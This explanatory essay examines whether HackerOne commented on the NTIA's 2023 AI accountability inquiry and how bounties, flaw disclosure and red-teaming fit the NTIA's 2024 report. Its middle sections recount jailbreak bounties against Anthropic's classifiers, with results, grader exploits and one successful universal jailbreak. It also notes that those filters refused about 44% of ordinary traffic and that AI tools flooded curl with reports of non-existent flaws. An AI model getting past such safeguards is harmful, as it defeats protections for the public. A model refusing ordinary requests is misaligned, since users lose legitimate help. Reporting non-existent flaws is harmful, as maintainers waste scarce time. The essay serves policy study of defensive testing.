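# HackerOne's 2023 comment to the NTIA on AI accountability

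## What did the NTIA ask in 2023, and what did HackerOne answer?

In April 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US Department of Commerce agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, asked the public how to hold companies that build and deploy AI systems accountable. HackerOne, a San Francisco company that organises outside hackers to look for flaws in its clients' software, urged adversarial testing of AI systems (red-teaming), payment for reported flaws (bug bounties), and channels through which outsiders can report flaws (third-party vulnerability disclosure).

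Neither the text of HackerOne's reply to the NTIA nor a reliable account of it has turned up. The NTIA's full request is on record, as are some of HackerOne's filings with government agencies from before and shortly after the request. Those filings show what the company generally wanted from government, but not what it wrote to the NTIA about AI.

### The request for comment

The NTIA published its request on 13 April 2023 in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, with a deadline of 12 June. It asked about voluntary and regulatory ways to provide "assurance", by which it meant reliable evidence for outsiders that an AI system is legal, effective, ethical, safe and otherwise trustworthy. The agency said it would use the answers to write a report. In the introduction to that report, *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), the NTIA describes two parts of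 accountability: developers and deployers can assure others that their systems deserve trust, and they face consequences when the systems do not.

Most of the request concerns audits and assessments. The NTIA acknowledged that the two terms aren't used consistently, but an assessment is often a company's own review of its system, while an audit is often an outsider's review, at one point in time, against accepted benchmarks. Independent audits could be "white box", with the company's cooperation and substantial access to its models, or "black box", done adversarially without the company's help. Black-box auditing is the closest thing in the request to what HackerOne's hackers do. The agency also relayed known concerns that an audit with too narrow a scope can create a "false sense" of assurance, that auditors may not get enough access to the system or its data, and that there may not be enough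 qualified people to do the work.

Then came 34 questions. These are the ones that bear on testing by outsiders:

| Question | What the NTIA asked |
|---|---|
| 1b | What external audits and assessments are most useful for, and what internal ones are |
| 11 | What AI policy can learn from accountability in cybersecurity, privacy, finance and other areas |
| 15c | Whether specific practices, such as liability waivers, would make credible audits easier |
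| 21 | What keeps information from outside examiners, and which policies would ease access for researchers and other third parties |
| 24 | What stands in the way of independent audits, "whether cooperative or adversarial" |
| 27 | Whether intellectual property rights, terms of service and contracts help or hinder accountability |
| 30b | Whether regulation should focus on widening auditors' and researchers' access to AI systems |
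| 31 and 32 | What government should fund, and which incentives it should explore |

Questions 15c and 27 come closest to addressing the legal position of outside testers, since a company's terms of service may forbid their testing. But the NTIA framed both questions around audits and did not explicitly ask whether someone who tests an AI system uninvited should be protected from lawsuits.

The NTIA mentioned bounties in a list of ideas it had collected from other people's writing. One was "incentivizing effective audits and assessments through bounties, prizes, and subsidies". The footnote cites Twitter's July 2021 announcement of its first "algorithmic bias bounty challenge" and a 2020 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, who proposed wider use of bounties to find safety, bias and privacy problems in AI systems. The agency said it particularly wanted views on the ideas in this list,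 so HackerOne, which sells bounty programs, had a direct invitation to comment.

By contrast, neither red-teaming nor vulnerability disclosure appears in the request. Commenters could still raise them, because the instructions invited comment on relevant questions the NTIA had not asked. Red-teaming was also already being discussed publicly by the deadline. On 4 May the White House had announced that leading AI developers would open their systems to public evaluation that summer at DEF CON 31, a large hacker conference. The Anti-Defamation League, a civil rights organisation, argued for red-teaming in its *CTS Comment to NTIA* (2023), so HackerOne would not have been alone in doing so.

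NTIA (2023) reported roughly 1,447 written comments four days after the deadline. Its final report gives the number as over 1,440 unique comments and says an NTIA employee read each one. About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves. In the full version of that report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, Goodman (2024) writes that nearly half of these individuals were alarmed that generative AI was training on copyrighted works without consent, payment or credit. About 175 comments came from organisations or people representing them. Industry submitted some 48% of these, or about 84 comments, which would include a filing by HackerOne.

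### HackerOne's business and its interest

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws that fall within its published rules. A vulnerability disclosure programme, or VDP, is more basic. It provides a published channel and rules for reporting flaws to an organisation, with or without payment. AI red-teaming means testing an AI system as an adversary would, to find security flaws or harmful outputs. Good-faith research is testing that aims to find and fix flaws and takes care to avoid harm. HackerOne uses the term to distinguish the hackers it wants the law to protect from ordinary intruders.

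HackerOne's *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026) lists the company's current services as bug bounty, vulnerability disclosure, pentesting (a commissioned attempt to break into a system), AI red teaming and code security. Its list of customers includes Amazon, Anthropic, Goldman Sachs and the US Department of Defense. In a separate post, HackerOne mentions supporting a "flaw bounty" with Anthropic that offered money for faults in an AI system.

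The company described itself differently in a press release on 13 April 2023, the day the NTIA published its request. HackerOne (2023) said it combined ethical hackers' expertise with asset discovery and continuous assessment, and did not mention AI in that description. Google, Microsoft, PayPal and the Department of Defense were already customers.

HackerOne stands to gain if a government agency names bug bounties or VDPs as good practice, because organisations that want to meet the standard will look for someone to run them. Legal protection for researchers also helps HackerOne, whose business needs a steady supply of people willing to probe other people's systems. The company probably also has a reason to oppose strict duties on AI developers, since some of its customers build AI. These interests don't make HackerOne's arguments wrong, but its advice on how to find flaws comes from a seller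 of the service and needs support from evidence the company did not produce.

The press release of 13 April announced the Hacking Policy Council, an industry lobbying group that HackerOne founded with Bugcrowd, Google, Intel, Intigriti and Luta Security, in conjunction with the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. Bugcrowd and Intigriti compete with HackerOne in bug bounties but were willing to work with it on policy. According to the Center, the Council's goals include creating a more favourable legal environment for vulnerability disclosure, bug bounties and good-faith security research, and preventing new legal restrictions on that research. Ilona Cohen, then HackerOne's chief policy and legal officer, sat on the Council's advisory committee.

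In the release, HackerOne argued that overly restrictive older laws create uncertainty and discourage good-faith research, and that new rules can also do damage if they force companies to report vulnerabilities too early. It also said that many organisations still rely on secrecy, citing its own survey, in which 64% of respondents admitted to a culture of "security through obscurity". These arguments are about software security in general, and HackerOne was making them on the day the NTIA opened its inquiry.

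### The comment and the state of the record

The NTIA posted the comments on Regulations.gov, the federal site for public consultations, under docket NTIA-2023-0005. A separate document, NTIA-2023-0005-1452, lists each commenter's name and comment number. It would show whether HackerOne filed a comment, but it has not yet been checked. Checking it is the first step for anyone who wants to cite the comment.

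HackerOne's *Public Policy* page, which lists the company's policy filings, includes no comment to the NTIA from 2023. The entries for that year are a response to a UK consultation on the Computer Misuse Act (6 April), a response on a US form for attesting to secure software (23 June), two sets of comments on drafts from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (12 July and 6 November), and comments on copyright law and generative AI research (21 December). The December entry is the earliest on the list with AI in its title.

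That is weak evidence against the comment's existence, because the list goes back only to September 2020 and so omits at least one earlier filing with the NTIA. The 2023 comment's date, signatory, recommendations, reasoning and omissions are still unknown.

The earlier filing is a comment on consumer privacy dated 8 November 2018. The Commerce Department had proposed that organisations take "reasonable security measures" and meet or exceed current best practices. HackerOne (2018) asked it to specify those practices and to name coordinated vulnerability disclosure as one of them. In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw reports it to the organisation responsible, and the two work together on the fix and on when to make the flaw public. The company argued, roughly, that consumers most need a lower risk of data breaches, that coordinated disclosure lowers that risk, and that businesses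 should not have to wait for enforcement actions to learn what "reasonable" means.

HackerOne relied mostly on official sources for support. It cited a white paper from the majority staff of a House committee, a Justice Department framework for disclosure programmes, Food and Drug Administration guidance on medical devices, an international standard (ISO 29147), and a provisional addition to NIST's cybersecurity framework. It also reminded the NTIA of the agency's own earlier work on disclosure. These sources show that disclosure had become respectable by 2018, but HackerOne offered no measurement of how many breaches it prevents.

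HackerOne endorsed the department's flexible, outcome-based approach and agreed that burdensome rules do not necessarily protect privacy better. But it also wanted the Federal Trade Commission to have the resources and authority to enforce privacy law, and wanted companies to tell consumers promptly when someone had compromised their data for nefarious uses. HackerOne did not ask for bug bounties by name or for legal protection for researchers, and it did not mention AI. Deborah Chang, who signed the comment, was vice president for business development and policy in 2018, so she was in charge of both winning business and advising governments.

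Of the HackerOne filings whose wording is known, the closest in time to the NTIA's deadline came a month after it, on 12 July 2023. NIST was revising SP 800-171, its security requirements for contractors and other outside organisations that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. One requirement covers scanning for vulnerabilities and lets organisations decide which scanning their systems need. HackerOne (2023) suggested that NIST explicitly mention bug bounty programmes there as "one of several viable options" for meeting the requirement. The change would not have required anyone to run a bounty, but a contractor that ran one could have cited it as a way of complying.

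In both filings, made nearly five years apart, HackerOne asks an agency that has written a general duty to be secure to add the company's kind of service to the text. Nobody has produced a HackerOne comment to the NTIA on AI accountability. Such a comment could easily have made a similar request, since the NTIA had already listed bounties among its ideas and asked what could be learned from cybersecurity, but that is a guess and can't replace the document itself.

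HackerOne's known views on testing AI date from 2 February 2024, when it answered a NIST request that followed from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. HackerOne (2024) called red teaming an important security activity but warned against substituting it for other safeguards such as vulnerability management. It also recommended a technical guide to AI testing, coordinated disclosure, and "bias bounties" for harms unrelated to security and safety. The Hacking Policy Council also addressed testing and red teaming in its answer to the same NIST request. No filing by the Council on the NTIA's 2023 request has been found, but the same index, which would show one, has not been checked.

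Like the 2024 filing, the 2023 comment is said to cover red-teaming, bounties and disclosure. HackerOne may well have made much the same points twice, eight months apart, or someone may have attributed the 2024 filing's contents to the wrong agency and year.

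## How would bounties, disclosure and red-teaming hold AI developers to account?

Bounties and disclosure programmes give a company evidence from outsiders about its own faults. They are weaker at imposing consequences, which the NTIA also includes in accountability, because the company usually decides what counts as a fault, when to fix it and when the finder may talk about it.

### One report from start to finish

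Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in Anthropic's website that lets one customer read another's files. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a public bug bounty on HackerOne, and the bounty's rules of 7 May 2026 show what would happen if the researcher reported the flaw.

The researcher first checks the scope, meaning the systems and faults the company will consider. Anthropic's bounty covers its infrastructure and code, so this hole is in scope. The bounty excludes phishing Anthropic's staff and flooding its servers with traffic. The researcher must stop once they have shown the hole exists, and can't keep any customer data. They then submit a report through HackerOne with a working demonstration and steps that Anthropic can repeat.

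The company then triages the report, checking whether it is genuine, in scope and new. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. If two people report the same vulnerability, Anthropic pays only the first, and only if it can reproduce the problem. Anthropic decides at its "sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists. If it confirms one, it promises to act promptly "to the extent feasible", but it sets no deadline for a fix.

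The researcher may not tell anyone about the vulnerability until Anthropic gives written confirmation. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing, but it sets no date after which they may publish without that confirmation. By contrast, Google researchers who got ChatGPT to leak training data told OpenAI privately, waited the customary 90 days and then published, as Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee recount in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024). A company facing such a deadline knows the public will learn of the vulnerability even if it does nothing.

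In a bounty programme, companies typically pay more for more severe faults. Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same cause, and may pay $100 for a report that only leads it to change its documentation. A vulnerability disclosure programme without rewards otherwise works in much the same way.

### When the fault is in a model's output

If the researcher had instead got Claude to give dangerous instructions, Anthropic's public bounty would not have covered it. The bounty excludes jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards), harmful answers and made-up facts, which Anthropic asks people to email to a separate address.

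Cattell and colleagues argue that such faults don't fit a process designed for software. People expect a model to make some mistakes, so one spam message in an inbox is hardly evidence against a spam filter, but an easily repeated way of getting spam through it is. They also give the example of a malware detector whose maker promises to flag no more than one in 1,000 harmless files. A customer who scans 100,000 harmless files should expect about 100 false alarms, so a report listing 50 doesn't show that the maker broke its promise. To show that, a researcher would need a fair sample, and often only the company has the data. Some outputs, however, are unacceptable even once, as when Google's image software labelled a Black person a gorilla.

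Faults are also harder to reproduce. Companies change hosted models without showing users which version they are using, so a fault may disappear before someone checks it, or return in a later model. A fix may require retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose.

Cattell and colleagues propose "coordinated flaw disclosure" to deal with this. The developer first publishes a model card, a document that states what the system is meant to do and lists known problems the developer won't take reports about. A researcher submits inputs and outputs that seem to violate the card. The developer checks whether the examples support the report, and then whether they violate the card. If the developer rejects the report, the researcher can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential data the developer won't show the researcher. Automatic tests keep checking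 for the flaws the developer has accepted.

The panel addresses a real difficulty, since the developer may be the only one able to verify a flaw. The model card is a less convincing measure, because developers can limit what they are accountable for by promising little in it. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that the AI company Mistral essentially excluded many flaws from reporting by releasing a base model for others to build on. They want common standards for model cards, which didn't exist when they wrote.

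People also disagree about how serious an AI flaw is. Security teams have a common scoring system for software vulnerabilities, but in mid-2026 Anthropic wrote that nobody had an agreed one for jailbreaks. It proposed a five-level scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack still takes, and how easily attackers can find the technique. A jailbreak that lets a model find a vulnerability no other tool can detect would rate as severe, but would rate zero once every scanner detects that vulnerability. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were helping to develop the scale. That gives developers a large say in how seriously they and others take reports about their own models.

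A flaw in one company's model may well exist in its competitors' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Someone who finds a flaw therefore has to contact each company, using forms with 7 to 53 fields. Most forms have a field for the model's name but no standard field for its version or for how the finder accessed it, which developers need to know to fix the problem. Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to many recipients, and security researchers tried prototypes of it on real flaws. It is not yet known whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

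### HackerOne's case to NIST

In its February 2024 comments to NIST, HackerOne warned in one sentence, without explanation, against relying on red-teaming alone. The warning makes sense because a red team usually works for a limited time on assigned objectives. The developer still needs a way to hear about faults that turn up afterwards, and people to fix them. HackerOne said engagements of 15 to 60 days had worked best for testing specific aspects of AI safety, with continuous testing for systems that change rapidly.

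HackerOne wanted a guide from NIST that would explain what each kind of test is for, how to run it and how to measure the results. The government was using "AI red teaming" for several different techniques, which HackerOne thought people were likely to confuse. It offered its own methods as a starting point. Testers need precise objectives, because vague ones bring in reports that meet their wording but not their purpose. HackerOne recommended paying testers a fixed fee as well as bounties, which seems sensible, since a bounty alone pays nothing to someone who tests carefully and finds nothing. Because testers may come across disturbing material, they should be consenting adults with access to mental health support.

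The comments cite a HackerOne article, *An Emerging Playbook for AI Red Teaming With HackerOne*, for these methods. In it, Rice, Sherrets and Prins describe a team of 18 that made 26 valid findings in 24 hours and more than 100 in two weeks. They don't name the client, say how serious most of the findings were, or compare the results with what the client's own staff could have found in that time. So the numbers show that outsiders can find a lot quickly, but not that they find more than insiders.

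HackerOne argues that developers, who already accept outside reports of security holes, should also accept reports of discrimination and other harms. These reports would go through a separate process because judging them takes different skills. Bias bounties would then pay people to look for unfairness that the developers' own tests had missed. As evidence, HackerOne cites Twitter's 2021 challenge, which it helped run and in which participants found biases in Twitter's image-cropping algorithm. The challenge is a useful precedent, but it is only one case. HackerOne also asked for existing liability protections to cover this kind of work.

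HackerOne's request two years later was narrower. Its *Comments on NIST Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (29 January 2026) welcomed the draft's inclusion of red-teaming and vulnerability disclosure but objected that NIST had left out bug bounties, which HackerOne had asked for in March 2025. The company now suggested adding them to a specific subcategory, on identifying and analysing risks, including those that outsiders report. It argued that bounties keep testing going on live systems and can catch problems such as data leaks that other tests may miss, but it gave no figures. The request no longer included bias bounties, perhaps only because this NIST document is about cybersecurity.

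The draft already mentioned vulnerability disclosure, so HackerOne was in effect asking NIST to recognise the value of paying for reports. Its case therefore depends on whether paying brings in reports of flaws that an unpaid programme would miss.

### Anthropic's bounty on HackerOne

In August 2024 Anthropic offered, through HackerOne, to pay outsiders to attack a safeguard it had not yet released. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no tech company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. But Anthropic wrote in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* that it already ran an invite-only program with HackerOne for safety flaws in its public models.

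The safeguard had two filters, one for what users type and one for what the model answers, meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that 800 people applied to test it. Anthropic invited 405 based on their available time, experience and ethical judgement, and an estimated 183 actively took part.

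Anthropic gave the participants ten forbidden questions and a description of the system. It was looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to all ten. An answer counted toward an award if it scored at least half as well as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, with less for reports that answered fewer questions.

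Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues instead required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five. Anthropic paid $95,000, including almost $3,000 for surveys about the hours participants had worked. That's about $20 per estimated hour of testing, which seems cheap for this kind of work.

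The result was less reassuring than it sounds, because the filters refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. Participants were paid once they reached half the detail, so they had limited reason to look for stronger attacks. Many of the best reports also exploited the automatic grading rather than defeating the filters, so some scores overstated how much dangerous help the model had given. One report did look like a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to an ordinary software bug in how it had deployed the system.

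Anthropic then opened a version of the system to the public for a week, with questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results:

| | Invited bounty | Public challenge, 3–10 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Estimated testing time | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242–7,417) | About 3,700 hours |
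| Top award | $15,000 per report | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline case |

Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. The questions and rules had changed by then, so the second result doesn't contradict the first. An automatic grader also gave participants quicker feedback than a real attacker could expect, which made the challenge easier in that respect. Still, anyone who took the first result as proof that the approach was secure would have been wrong within weeks.

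Anthropic continued the bounties, raising the top award to $25,000 in May 2025 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025) and later moving participants to its Claude Opus 4 model. A follow-up study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), kept the 50% threshold and used eight questions. In June 2026 Anthropic said that thousands of hours of internal and outside testing had found no universal jailbreak for its newer model, Fable 5. It then opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in that model.

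### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that the company being tested controls the test. It chooses what to pay for, and it may reject a report or leave it unanswered. Anthropic's main public bounty excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI's 2023 bounty excluded faults in the AI itself, according to Cattell and colleagues. Narrow scopes can be defended on practical grounds, since no company can pay for every bad answer a chatbot gives, and staff can respond faster if they know which reports matter. A researcher who disagrees with a decision can also use HackerOne's mediation process. But HackerOne works for the companies whose decisions it mediates, so an independent panel would be more credible. HackerOne told NIST in 2024 that it was critical for organisations to receive and respond to outside reports, but it proposed no penalty for developers that ignore such reports in either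 its 2024 or its 2026 comments.

A bounty also can't certify that a system has no flaws, as Anthropic's experience shows. HackerOne doesn't claim otherwise, and in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* it recommends red-teaming in addition to other safety and security practices. A failed attack is still informative if the developer publishes who took part, how long they spent, what they were trying to do and how much they could earn, but it means very little without those details. Anthropic published all of them for its invited bounty, along with the refusal rate.

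HackerOne sells bounties, so a customer's account of one is useful. The most detailed is by Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. He writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, about curl's bounty, which uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities between April 2019 and January 2026 and paid more than $100,000 in rewards, or over $1,100 per vulnerability. Stenberg says it certainly made curl better.

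Then AI made it easy to write plausible reports about flaws that didn't exist. The share of reports that curl could confirm fell from more than 15% to less than 5% in 2025. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March, mainly because GitHub lacked features the team needed, but did not bring back the rewards. Curl may have been unusual. According to HackerOne's figures, other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no comparable increase in reports.

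The quality of reports soon improved. In *The pressure*, Stenberg writes that they are better than ever and that curl now gets more than one a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. Checking and fixing them takes up nearly all Stenberg's working days. Curl is getting more and better reports without a bounty than it did with one. AI tools improved over the same period, so the effect of money is hard to isolate, but curl's experience still somewhat weakens HackerOne's argument that NIST should name bounties as well as disclosure programmes.

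HackerOne has run into the same problem. In spring 2026 it paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, the fund that had paid curl's rewards. The fund had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% of payouts for discoveries and 20% for fixes, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. HackerOne said AI was speeding up discovery and that this balance needed to change. Google had stopped accepting AI reports in March, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026).

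The bounty companies have responded mainly by screening reports more strictly. *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, published by Computing, reports that HackerOne has introduced automated tools to check whether findings are real, and that its chief executive, Kara Sprague, has warned against dismissing AI-generated reports because many are now of higher quality. Stenberg's experience supports her point about quality. But screening only removes bad reports, and curl now has too few people to deal with the good ones. Large AI developers can afford to hire more staff, though a flaw may still be slow to fix if the model needs retraining. In its 2024 comments, HackerOne encouraged organisations to publish statistics on the flaws they find and fix, which would at least let outsiders see whether a developer was keeping up.

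## Which of these ideas appear in the NTIA's 2024 report?

The NTIA endorsed red-teaming and bounties in the report it published on 27 March 2024. It wrote much less about vulnerability disclosure. It discussed but did not recommend a safe harbor, which would legally protect people who test AI systems in good faith. The NTIA did not name HackerOne in the report or its 400 footnotes, and it had other sources for all of these ideas.

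### The accountability chain

NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* describes a three-step accountability chain. Developers and deployers release information about their systems. Outsiders use it to evaluate those systems, for example by auditing or red-teaming them. Courts, regulators and customers then act on what the evaluators find.

The NTIA calls the information and the evaluations "inputs" because neither holds anyone accountable on its own. Goodman, the report's principal author, gives the example of a rule that makes developers disclose training data and their models' limitations. The rule achieves little unless a regulator, a litigant or a buyer uses what the developers disclose. A bounty report likewise achieves little unless someone uses it. The NTIA concentrated on inputs and left most questions about liability to courts, agencies and legislatures.

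The report found that developers disclose different amounts of information. Meta broke down the training data for its LLaMA model by source, but for Llama 2 it disclosed only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". OpenAI declined to give details of GPT-4's size, hardware or training data. Goodman argues that such differences make it hard to compare models, or to tell whether a company is withholding information or doesn't have it. These differences would also hamper the flaw-reporting scheme that Cattell and colleagues later proposed, in which researchers judge a model against its developer's published description.

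Outsiders also need access, and how much depends on what they want to find out. To check whether a system discriminates, a researcher may need only its inputs and outputs. But the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studied dangerous capabilities in AI models, told the NTIA that auditors should be able to simulate the access of someone who had stolen the model. People in a public bounty usually have about the same access as a customer, so they can't do that kind of test. Goodman wants companies to vet researchers before giving them access to sensitive components, much as Anthropic later vetted applicants for its invited bounty.

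NTIA (2024) derived eight sets of recommendations from the chain. In three, it asks federal agencies for guidance on audits, standard disclosures, and how liability law applies to AI. Under another two, the government would pay for people, tools and research. Under the remaining three, the government would require independent evaluations of high-risk systems where needed, increase its capacity to deal with risks that span industries, and make federal suppliers and grantees adopt sound AI practices.

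### Red-teaming, bounties and disclosure

Bounties come under the fourth recommendation, on people and tools. In the executive summary, the NTIA proposes supporting independent evaluation and red-teaming through "prizes, bounties, and research support". In the full version in section 6, it asks only for "independent red-teaming support" and doesn't mention bounties. The NTIA probably shortened the list, since it praises bounties elsewhere, but an official who read only the detailed recommendations wouldn't learn that bounties were included.

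The reason for the support is in section 3.3.1, on the shortage of qualified evaluators. Anthropic had told the NTIA that red-teaming talent was concentrated inside private AI labs, which leaves fewer people to test the labs' products independently. Goodman lists bounties and competitions among the ways to support adversarial testing. The NTIA was more concerned with finding enough testers, whereas HackerOne presented bounties to NIST in 2026 mainly as a way to keep testing live systems.

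In the same section, Goodman warns that nondisclosure agreements can limit what red teams tell the public, so their findings contribute less to accountability. Goodman doesn't apply this warning to bounties, but it is also relevant to those that restrict what researchers may publish, as Anthropic's does. The NTIA also doesn't ask whether people who depend on a developer for rewards are independent of it, although it relays that concern about auditors, because the companies they audit usually pay them.

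The NTIA also uses two definitions of red-teaming. Section 3.3.1 defines it as "the practice of outside researchers using adversarial tactics" to look for weaknesses. The glossary borrows a definition from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, under which dedicated teams do most of the red-teaming, often "in collaboration with developers of AI". A developer's own staff could satisfy the glossary's definition but not the one in section 3.3.1. Federal support for "red-teaming" could therefore go to very different kinds of work. HackerOne had complained to NIST about this kind of confusion a month before the report came out.

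Section 5.4 covers lessons from cybersecurity and privacy. Commenters disagreed about how useful these were: some thought existing practices could already handle AI, some wanted to adapt them, and others thought they were the wrong model. Goodman then lists several ideas from the commenters who wanted to adapt them:

- encouraging companies to make "responsible disclosure" of flaws easier
- running red-teaming exercises
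- launching bug bounties for AI vulnerabilities
- modelling AI vulnerability disclosures on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the system that gives each known software flaw a standard name

The NTIA calls these sound ideas that "merit further consideration, especially a bounty program for AI vulnerability detection". This is its strongest statement in favour of bounties, but it is only a call to consider them. The NTIA does not say who would run the programme, what would count as a vulnerability or how much it would cost.

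The report gives less attention to disclosure, and does not recommend that AI developers set up vulnerability disclosure programmes. Its closest recommendation is a national database of AI incidents, with a platform for receiving reports. Goodman compares it to the safety-report databases of the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration. Such a database would help the government spot patterns, but a researcher who wants a flaw fixed needs to reach the developer. Goodman also warns that a badly defined system could attract too many reports, a problem the curl project later had with its bug bounty.

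These passages don't require developers to run bounties or accept reports. The NTIA wanted to require some independent evaluations of high-risk systems, and since it counts red-teaming as evaluation, an agency could in principle require red-teaming too. The NTIA lists bounties only among the things the government should support.

### Legal protection for testers

Section 3.1.3 lists three risks of giving outsiders access to AI systems. Companies may lose trade secrets or expose their safeguards to misuse, and evaluators may reveal other people's personal data. Companies may also accuse researchers of infringing copyright, breaching a contract or getting around terms of service. Goodman reports that several commenters proposed a safe harbor for research into AI risks.

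The footnote to that sentence cites section 5.1, on financial auditing, but the discussion is in section 4.1, on liability. Goodman writes there that only "a small minority" of commenters addressed safe harbors, and that they had two different kinds in mind.

One proposal would protect companies that build or use AI. Senator Dick Durbin warned against exempting them from liability for the harm they cause, and Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, also opposed liability waivers. The other proposal would protect researchers, and perhaps some auditors, who evaluate AI systems in good faith. Researchers at Boston University and the University of Chicago supported it, as did a Mozilla project on auditing tools, which wanted to protect outside auditors from retaliation when they publish unfavourable results. The two proposals share a name but little else, so an objection to protecting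 developers is not a reason to deny protection to the people who evaluate their systems.

The NTIA said policymakers should examine the options thoroughly and consult both the people affected and those who would gain protection. Neither the eight recommendations in the executive summary nor the fuller text in section 6 includes a safe harbor. On liability, Goodman says only that independent evaluation may depend on "protection from liability (e.g., perhaps for researchers)". The NTIA wanted the government to convene legal experts and other interested people to study liability.

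That was cautious, given that the NTIA wanted many more outsiders to test AI systems and knew that fear of lawsuits was deterring some of them. Funding would not remove that fear. But the NTIA could not change the law itself, and few commenters had given it detailed proposals.

### Did HackerOne influence the report?

The NTIA credits other commenters with each of the ideas attributed to HackerOne. All of these ideas had also reached the agency by other routes:

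| Idea | Commenters the NTIA cites | Another route to the NTIA |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Anthropic, Microsoft | White House plans for DEF CON, May 2023 |
| Bug bounties | Google DeepMind | The NTIA's own request for comment, April 2023 |
| Disclosure of flaws | AI Policy and Governance Working Group | The NTIA's own work on disclosure, before 2018 |
| Standard names for AI flaws | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA) | The existing CVE system for software |
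| Safe harbor for researchers | The Working Group, Mozilla and three others | A question about liability waivers in the NTIA's request |

The NTIA usually cites commenters only as examples, so a comment from HackerOne could have informed the report even though the footnotes don't mention the company. Still, the footnote on bug bounties would have been the natural place to cite HackerOne, the best-known company in that business. Goodman instead cites Google DeepMind, followed by a LinkedIn post about a bias bounty at the Defense Department. This is some evidence that HackerOne either didn't send a detailed comment on bounties or sent one that made little impression.

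The NTIA's report cites Trail of Bits, a software security company, several times. Trail of Bits argued that audits should test whether a system does what its maker claims, rather than compare it with accepted benchmarks. The NTIA partly agreed, making the checking of claims the minimum for an audit, but it also wanted auditors to apply criteria that don't depend on the company's promises. Trail of Bits' comment plausibly influenced the report, since the two overlap on this specific point and a footnote connects them. There is no known comment from HackerOne, and no footnote cites the company.

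The AI Policy and Governance Working Group, an expert group, has a much stronger claim than HackerOne to have influenced the report. Goodman cites it in more than a dozen footnotes. The group wanted qualified researchers to have access to models, and a narrow safe harbor for companies and researchers who take part in audits in good faith. It also proposed that regulators make responsible disclosure a condition of certifying an AI system as trustworthy, which goes further than HackerOne's known requests to agencies. The NTIA called encouraging disclosure a sound idea but did not recommend making it a condition of certification.

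The White House may have influenced the report more than any commenter did. On 21 July 2023, less than six weeks after the comment deadline, it announced voluntary commitments from leading AI developers. According to Goodman's summary, the companies agreed to red-team their models and to give outsiders incentives to find and report problems. A bounty is the obvious incentive. Eight more companies made commitments in September. Since the NTIA advises the president, its staff had good reason to include these ideas even without HackerOne's comment.

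Similar wording would therefore prove little, even if the HackerOne comment were found and it recommended bounties. Showing influence would take more specific evidence, such as an unusual proposal that reappears in the report, a draft that changed after the NTIA received the comment, or a record of a meeting. The NTIA met many interested parties while preparing the report. HackerOne could also have influenced it indirectly through Google, a fellow founder of the Hacking Policy Council, but Google already knew about bug bounties. On the present evidence, HackerOne was at most one of several organisations recommending things the government already favoured.

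### The objection to audits

Audits attracted more attention than bounties. Bloomberg Law published *Commerce Department Calls for Sweeping Audits of AI Models* (2024) the day the report came out. "Sweeping" slightly overstated the proposal, because the NTIA wanted to require evaluations only "as needed" for high-risk systems and conceded that there might not yet be enough auditors for all of those.

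Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposed this approach. In a statement quoted in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Omaar said that focusing on regulation would not help the United States lead the world in adopting AI, and that businesses should be hiring developers and engineers, not "more auditors and lawyers". Omaar preferred voluntary frameworks because they can adapt more quickly as the technology changes.

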